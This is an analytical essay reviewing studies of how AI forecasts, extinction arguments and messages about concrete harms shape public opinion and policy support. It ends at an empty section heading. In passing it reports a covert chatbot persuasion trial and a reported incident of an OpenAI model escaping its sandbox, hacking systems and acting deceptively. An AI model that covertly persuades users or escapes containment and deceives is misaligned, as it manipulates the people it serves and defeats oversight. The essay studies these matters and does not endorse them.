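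One question was about the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, in this case 80%. The median forecast for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

All three groups expected a time horizon of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's median answers imply that AI would take about ten years to go from three-hour to eight-hour tasks. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. AI had already made the progress that the public expected by the end of the year, and even the experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks may prove much too late.

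The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The public's average barely changed during those nine months of constant news about AI, moving from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and experts widened.

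This suggests that experts' changes of mind reach the public slowly, or that the public discounts them. Panel members answer questions about AI every month, which makes them more engaged than most people, so the wider public may have moved even less. The finding also helps explain Menon and Zhang's result, because someone who doesn't expect AI to do a day's programming until 2037 will find it hard to believe that it could replace nurses by 2026. The experts would also have doubted that date. Their median forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning affordable AI that outperforms most skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, was 2050.

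The public is also less hopeful than the experts. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be positive. A campaign that faithfully passed on what experts think would therefore tell people that AI will be more powerful than they expect, and also that it will probably do more good. Its effect on support for oversight is hard to predict, because the first message might increase it and the second might reduce it. (An expert forecast of catastrophe is a different kind of message, closer to an argument about extinction.)

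### When a changed belief reaches policy

People can share a forecast and still want different policies. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, small declines in the share of people in the labour force and annual economic growth of 2.5%. But the groups differed widely on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public supported all three measures.

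This is less agreement than it seems, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public expects much slower progress when asked about specific abilities or the longer term. That should make the public less keen on a job guarantee than the economists are, but it is much keener. The difference must come largely from other views, such as whether such programmes work, what they cost and how much government should do, and reading a forecast doesn't change those. Economists also disagreed with each other mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it would arrive, so a forecast of its arrival date omits what experts find most uncertain.

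A message seems to move policy views more when it is about the same thing as the policy. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the text about AI saving energy was mainly about heating, cooling and the efficiency of buildings. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points on a 200-point scale, compared with a 20.5-point change in beliefs about AI and the environment. Support for regulating AI companies, which the text did not cover, fell by only 4.2 points. Margalit and Raviv's comments about the strengths and weaknesses of algorithms likewise changed support for using algorithms. Menon and Zhang's forecasts, by contrast, described a problem, and readers had to work out for themselves whether retraining or a basic income would help.

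A small effect on worry also becomes a smaller effect on policy views. Suppose a forecast raises worry about jobs by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry raises support for a basic income by 0.3. The forecast then raises support by 0.03. To detect that reliably, an experiment would need two groups of more than 17,000 people, each about seven times the size of Menon and Zhang's entire sample. Their null result on policy is therefore compatible with worry having a real influence on policy views, but it does show that a single forecast is a weak way to change those views through worry.

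Expert agreement may persuade people better than a predicted date does. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. The messages and the outcome both concerned beneficial uses of AI, so this is another case where the message closely matched the outcome measured. Forecasters of job losses can't easily use this approach because they have no consensus to cite.

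Forecasts could include a remedy. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, a statement by a fictitious politician who promised to protect workers raised support for government intervention for a time. That statement also differed from Menon and Zhang's forecasts in other ways, including its source, so a cleaner test of whether a remedy matters would add a specific policy to half of the forecasts.

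## Whether arguments about extinction change minds

A worker can compare a forecast about her own job with what she sees at work. She has no similar way to check the claim that AI could end humanity, so people who believe it have to persuade her by reasoning. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an abstract argument with three premises: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, nobody will work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be capable enough to gain the power they need. The conclusion is that if all three are true, AI will steer the future against human interests.

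Suppose an argument about extinction has three premises, and a reader gives each one a 50% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. She should then give the conclusion a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). An essay that raises her confidence in the second premise to 80% should raise her confidence in the conclusion only to 20%. Even a good argument about extinction may therefore change people's final estimates by only a few percentage points, which would be hard to detect in a small study.

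### Eleven arguments and the same question twice

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested ten arguments about extinction from AI, plus a sham one, on the American public. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Grace, who called it a "small and scrappy poll", published the results on 4 September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

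Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", a number often called p(doom). Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated p(doom) again.

Before reading, people's estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main round, the average for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3 points. After reading, 65% of people gave the same estimate, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. In a round of 500, that is about 100 people who went up and 75 who went down. If people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that wide would appear about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all.

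How often people changed their estimates also depended on how they entered them. Some typed a number, some dragged a slider, and others clicked a button marked with a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to land on the same number twice. Buttons should have hidden some changes, since someone who moves from 8% to 20% clicks the same button both times. Yet button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which surprised Grace.

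Buttons also produced substantially lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. Young suspects that the options "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If the layout of a form can shift answers this much, many people probably had no firm estimate for an argument to change. The buttons also affect the average, because Grace counted each one as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so 5–25% became about 11% rather than the midpoint, 15%.

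In some of the smaller rounds, each argument had counterarguments listed underneath. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The 21 to 7 split is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison between the two versions was not randomised, because people saw them in different rounds. One reader of the post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to test whether the arguments or just the order of the text caused the reversal.

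People's ratings of an argument were again a poor guide to its effect on their views. The sham argument was about how much AI might contribute to music production, but it had the same heading as the others, which introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, yet it ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of only two real arguments. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

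It would be a mistake to read much into the ranking of the real arguments. Only about 45 people read each one, and in a group that small the gap between the share going up and the share going down has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. The best performers concerned ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as the speed of change or dangerous tools, and they came ahead of arguments about AI as a rival species or a hostile agent. (In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk was the weakest of the themes tested.)

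The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it. One explanation is that its text gave 5% as an example of the "substantial credence" experts put on extinction, while the average participant had just answered 24%, so participants who trusted experts had good reason to lower their estimates. Others may not have trusted the experts. In the discussion under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one commenter complained that AI researchers had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI, and that their forecasts shift by 20 years with slight changes in wording.

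### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

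*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous poll of attendees taken before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That figure makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares converted each range to its midpoint, so the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one. The share who gave the same answer, 61%, is close to the 65% in the AI Impacts poll. The main difference is that changes at Harvard were more often upward, with nearly five people raising their answer for each one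 who lowered it, compared with four for every three in the poll.

People who knew least about the subject moved most, as the table shows. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Had heard or read about these arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
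| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Bayes' rule would predict this, since an argument that someone has already considered is not new evidence. But the 60% is only 9 of 15 people, and the fall among experts comes from only 2. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose views the talk changed might have underestimated how much they knew before it, and people it didn't move might have overestimated how much they knew. Either error would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

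About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 (72%) answered the first survey, 113 (63%) the second and 89 (49%) both. People who left early or lost interest could not affect the result. If nobody who missed either survey changed their mind, the average rise among everyone who attended was about 3 points.

The audience was also unusual to begin with, because an evening talk based on a book with that title attracts people who already worry about AI or are curious about the case for worrying. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The change measured in the room could still be real, but the same talk might not change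 the minds of people who would never have come.

The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the argument. Attendees had spent an hour thinking about extinction, knew what the speaker hoped they would conclude, and answered the same question again, probably with him still nearby. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymity reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. They found that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of real belief change. However, a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd could raise both estimates and confidence even if the reasons he gave had little effect.

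The organisers could easily have improved the design by asking a random half of the audience for their estimates before the talk and the other half afterwards, so that nobody answered twice. They could also have compared the change in estimates with the change among the audience at another talk in the same series.

### Three minutes of reading

A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, seems to show much larger effects. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a post that appears to date from early 2025, Wilson describes having 100 people each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks. The texts covered expert opinion, AI systems that take their goals too literally, an analogy between humanity and an eight-year-old who has to hire adults, and a story about people gradually losing control. The average participant spent three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards,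 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson's study can't support his claim of a definitive finding that short texts can raise concern, because he never asked what people thought beforehand and had no control group. He relied on people's own reports of having changed, which Graham and Coppock found unreliable. His form also encouraged people to report more concern by offering three degrees of "more concerned" but only one option each for "no change" and "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives.

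In the AI Impacts poll, which asked for an estimate before and after, only 20% of respondents raised theirs. The two studies used different texts and questions, but the gap between 79% and 20% suggests how much self-reports can exaggerate. Wilson found no significant difference between his four texts, each read by 25 people. The story about losing control scored highest. Expert opinion ranked second for concern but last in the AI Impacts poll, which is another reason not to trust either ranking.

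The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risk, surveys people before and after they see an article or video about AI. In the tests of news coverage reported in *AI X-Risk in the News*, an item from the *Economist* raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory also asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts them as converted if they add AI to the list or move it up afterward. According to a comment under *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, a 2025 post introducing a chatbot that argues the case for extinction risk, typical conversion rates are 30% to 65%. But people who have just watched a video about AI causing extinction will find AI easy to think of, so some may list it even if the video didn't convince them. The chatbot's makers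 had not yet run a controlled test of it.

### Longer texts and comparison groups

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander ran the most careful early test, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He asked his readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that advanced AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Since a birth date has nothing to do with a person's views on AI, the groups should have been alike.

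Concern rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Together, the four AI essays raised concern more than the placebo did, but their effects did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, though only 2,347 of the 3,627 people answered the follow-up. Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument. The average answer on whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile went from 6.4 to 6.8, and on whether it would then defeat humanity from 6.8 to 7.1. Answers on the other steps changed no more than these, and views on whether human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years did not change.

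Readers of Alexander's blog were probably hard to persuade with new arguments, since only 2% had never heard of the debate, but they were probably also well disposed towards him. Those with just "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the overall 0.5, so the experiment only weakly supports the Harvard finding about newcomers. One reader pointed out that people might have agreed out of politeness, since anyone could tell whether an essay was about AI. Still, the 0.5-point increase is more believable than the 2.5-point one because it was measured against a placebo, while the larger increase had no control group.

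Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave a less specialised sample more to read (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They recruited Americans through Prolific, and 97 of them read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, a set the researchers called "Doomsday", and passed a comprehension test. Other participants read neutral explanations of how AI systems work. Describing AI in human terms in those explanations made little or no difference to people's views.

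People who read the Doomsday texts came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors and found that the data fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change for views of AI's effect on society, and 37 times better for safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the texts changed readers' belief that humans may lose control of AI, even though that belief was much closer to the texts' subject.

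The result on society is the most reliable of the three because people answered the same question before and after. For loss of control and safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, and every participant got the two sets in the same order. If the second set was easier to agree with, answers would change without anyone changing their mind. The people who read neutral explanations answered the same two sets and could have served as a control group, but the researchers tested only whether the Doomsday group's change differed from zero.

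### How much argument, and in what form

A paragraph in a poll moved estimates by about one point, while an hour of talk and discussion moved them by six. The greater amount of argument could explain the difference, but the Harvard audience also chose to come and wanted to hear the case. Separating these influences requires an experiment that varies the amount of argument within one sample. The closest is the trial of covert persuasion by chatbot, which was about universal basic income.

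Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran that trial with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, starting in the summer of 2026, and reported it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The covert chatbot brought up a basic income only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 1 point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). The researchers calculated these figures by treating answers about a $1,500 monthly payment as votes and counting neutral answers as votes against. On the original five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by about half a point.

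One reason for the difference is that many people in the covert group never received an argument for the assigned side. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. The covert instruction raised the share of people who received at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for people who received an argument, about a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

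The covert arguments were also short. Sentences mentioning a basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for these arguments received more than twice as many as people whose conversations suggested few, but their views changed no more. Many brief mentions apparently do not have the same effect as one sustained argument.

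Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving it rose to 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. The researchers warn that these people may differ from the rest. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The two groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, so some of the effect of a directed conversation can last at least three weeks.

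The AI Impacts arguments resemble the passing remarks more than the open conversation. The summary of the three-premise argument above is about 80 words long, and its readers could not ask what it meant or say why they disagreed, as the Harvard audience could. But other experiments suggest that the amount of information matters more than the chance to interact. Argyle et al. (2025) found that a single generic message written by AI changed political attitudes, and that tailoring the message to the reader or letting people discuss it with the AI added little. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. They attribute AI's advantage to how much information it delivers quickly. When they limited AI to human speeds and message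 lengths, coached experts could match it.

This may apply less well to arguments about extinction. An advocate of a basic income can supply costs, trial results and examples from other countries. Someone arguing that AI will wipe out humanity can cite laboratory incidents and analogies but no past case, so lengthening the argument may add reasoning but little information.

Counterarguments may matter as much as length. In the AI Impacts poll, people who were shown counterarguments read them last, with no reply from the other side, and mostly lowered their estimates. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections and Soares replied to them in person. There, the self-described experts were the only group to move solely downwards. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections, though their evidence comes from only two people.

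The studies of the open conversation, the Harvard talk and the Doomsday texts all measure what happens when people give an argument their full attention. The covert experiment shows that this seldom happens in ordinary use. The chatbot raised a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked the topic partly because it connects to everyday worries about money and work. Human extinction seldom comes up in ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. A campaign could pay for the attention of people who would never attend a talk, but most of them would probably see something closer to 54 words than to an hour of argument.

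### Arguments put to AI experts

If unfamiliarity makes people easier to move, AI experts should be hard to shift on AI in general but not necessarily on safety. Many know a great deal about machine learning and little about arguments for catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090 people. Among them, 63% either did not know the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. (It refers to the tendency of very different AI systems to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off.)

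Severin Field randomly assigned each expert one of four readings. In one, Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, explains why it is hard to give AI the right goals. In the second, Bill Joy warns about powerful technologies in general, and in the third, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it did not discuss extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as whether "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

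Participants' views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the dramatic text did no better than the magazine article. Participants found Russell's text the most plausible. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between texts, of around 0.85 standard deviations in how much people's answers changed. It would probably have missed an effect as big as that of the open conversation about a basic income. Agreement with one of the nine statements also had limited room to rise, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

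Field thinks that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about how to control it, so the worry may have come first. Field also found that the experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Someone who expects AI to remain a tool will not find a story about a scheming machine relevant.

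A small study that exposed people to much more argument points the same way. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity this century. Participants encountered a great deal of new information and many opposing opinions. Dylan Matthews, in an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, argues that missing information and lack of contact with the other side can't explain the disagreement, because the exercise would then have changed people's views more. That fits Field's two clusters better than it fits his explanation that sceptics have not read enough.

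## Whether concrete harms persuade better than catastrophe

Few campaigners can spend an hour discussing extinction with the public, so some want to talk about other harms first. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, with Jai Bhambra and Rowan Emslie, advise campaigners to start with harms to jobs and children. They take the danger of catastrophe seriously, and hope that public anger over harms such as suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect people from larger dangers.

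### What the October 2025 message test measured

Trippenbach and his colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A message scores well if people pick it as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

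Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers measured which messages people found compelling, which is a poor guide to which ones change minds. They had no control group and did not measure beliefs before and after reading. MaxDiff also makes people pick a best and a worst message, even if all four alarmed them or none did. Extinction messages could therefore come last and still have a sizeable effect, or jobs messages could come first and have none.

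The ranking also depends on which messages the researchers wrote. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Extinction might also have scored differently with three other messages.

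Trippenbach and his colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The first explanation fits their own results badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also remind people of death, scored better than messages about extinction. The harm AI could do to children was also one of the strongest themes, and the focus groups brought up the suicides of two teenagers as examples.

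Participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about work, but they rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Mutz also found that people tend to treat economic hardship as a private matter. Jobs may therefore not produce the most political pressure, even though they were the highest-scoring theme.

### A trial that offered a real petition

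A stronger test randomly assigns people to read about different harms and then gives them a chance to act. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran such a trial in March 2026. The trial was preregistered and included 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

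The British trial is better evidence than the MaxDiff test that extinction is a weak theme for mobilising people. But the index scores don't show how many more people acted after reading about one harm than another, so a large gap on the index could correspond to a modest gap in petition signatures. Social Change Lab planned eight experimental conditions in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund funding proposal for this kind of trial. If the British trial kept to that number, about 430 people read about each harm, and the difference in petition signing between any two groups has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

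Jobs also came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, so it cannot show whether jobs would still have come first if it had included one.

The essay's author says that anger, harm that is happening now, and concern for others moved people to act. Of the emotions measured, only anger predicted action. But the trial randomised what people read, not how angry they felt, and people who were already angry at technology companies may have been more likely both to feel angry again and to sign.

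### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

Campaigners also want to know which sentence in a speech or advertisement loses the audience. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, and software averages their reactions moment by moment. A moderator can then ask them why the average fell at a particular phrase.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Engagious recommends a script that begins with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. The script then describes a recent incident, turns to future catastrophes and ends with specific government measures.

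The first-round script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became public. According to the second script, an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives with this story and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

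The story may well have made the difference, but the test cannot establish that because Engagious made other changes at the same time. The second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. AI was also in the news between the rounds. The firm did not test its recommended order against another one either. It built the script on the hypothesis that a script should win trust with present problems before raising catastrophe. To find out whether the order matters, a campaigner would have to give half the participants the same material in a different order.

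The summary gives no scores or number of participants. If each round had 20 conservatives, and their ratings on a 0–100 dial had a standard deviation of 25, the difference between the two rounds would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Groups this small are good for finding out why an argument fails. The line about AI making people dumber failed because users did not believe it applied to them, which a survey score alone would not show. But small groups can't reliably measure how large an effect is or how common a reaction is among conservatives generally. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* deals with this problem by combining focus groups and real-time tests of five policy messages with a representative survey of 2,774 British adults.

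In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If that result holds in a larger sample, campaigners for these policies may not need to first convince people that AI poses an extinction risk.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

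Some critics want less talk about extinction for a different reason, fearing that it distracts from harms AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* accuses company executives of using the subject to divert attention from evidence of current harm.

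Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three preregistered experiments on the survey platform Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in content but not tone.

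The researchers asked whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the answers compared with the control group.

| Belief | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
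| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The significance labels allow for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi preregistered.

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May. People who had just read about the end of humanity may have thought biased hiring software less serious by comparison. The larger June experiment did not repeat the result. Its estimate was +0.11 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which rules out all but a small fall. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though the two experiments together do not rule out a slight effect.

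*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post sympathetic to concern about extinction, cites the result as evidence that worries about AI generally reinforce each other. The February experiment supports this stronger claim, since the extinction headlines also made immediate harms seem more plausible, but the effect was weaker in June. The safest conclusion is that one kind of worry doesn't reduce the other.

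The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, goes too far in the other direction when it says that people worry much more about present risks. Respondents rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of both about equally. The equal impact ratings are odd if respondents took existential harm to mean the end of humanity, and they suggest that many did not answer the impact question literally.

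The experiments measured what readers thought within minutes of seeing a few headlines, whereas AlgorithmWatch's accusation is about executives influencing the public debate. Legislators' time is also far more limited than readers' capacity to worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that such talk distracts from present harms largely unsupported, partly because attention to those harms has sometimes grown alongside it. But that paper appeared in January 2025, well before extinction became a mainstream subject.

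Hoes and Gilardi's results give critics of extinction talk little reason to expect that the public would care more about bias or job losses without it. The results also complicate the advice from Trippenbach and his colleagues. If people pushed away reminders of death, headlines about extinction should have had little effect, but they raised belief that AI could cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A message can therefore change what people believe about catastrophe and still be a poor way to get them to sign a petition.

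### Message tests for a political party

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works with Democrats, tested more than 1,000 short videos in experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (March 2026) reports that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One sample script warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed job, healthcare and protection from losing one's home, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

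The experiments measured support for a party, not beliefs about AI. A viewer might support Democrats more because of the healthcare guarantee while expecting no more job losses than before. The script also combines a frightening forecast, an enemy and a remedy, so the experiments can't show which of them worked.

A second set of slides, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), prepared with the climate coalition America Is All In, gives separate results for messages that candidates for governor might use. The strongest message added 1.9 percentage points of support by promising that people, not machines, would make important decisions about healthcare, job applications and legal rights. Protection from AI scams added 1.7 points, and children's safety and artists' rights each added 1.3. Two messages attacking data centres, partly for raising energy bills,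 added 0.6 each. The slides include no message about extinction.

Blue Rose concludes that frames about abstract ideas, such as fairness and corruption, work less well. Its examples don't fit that description neatly, since an electricity bill is concrete and the principle that humans should make important decisions is fairly abstract. The differences are also very small. A simple comparison of two groups would need more than 100,000 people per message to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an effect of 1.9 points from one of 1.3. Adjusting for how people voted before may let Blue Rose use fewer people, but the slides give no margins of error.

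### ITIF's objection

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank favourable to the technology industry, calls the first set of slides a Democratic messaging document presented as research on public opinion.

Several of ITIF's criticisms are fair. In one question, Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and giving companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. The first option won by 58% to 20%. Someone who thinks that new technology makes most workers better off could only choose "not sure". ITIF also points out that mainstream economic research does not support the forecast that 75% of jobs will disappear, and the slides cite no source for it.

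Other criticisms are weaker. ITIF says Blue Rose primed people by telling them the economy was rigged before asking about AI. But according to the slides, the question about a rigged system comes from a December 2025 survey and the question about workers and profits from a different survey in March 2026. ITIF also accuses the firm of burying a balanced result, that 44% of people were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, beneath the finding that 69% thought that AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both results are on the same slide, along with a third that ITIF leaves out, that 39% were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 18% optimistic.

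### Who chooses the messages

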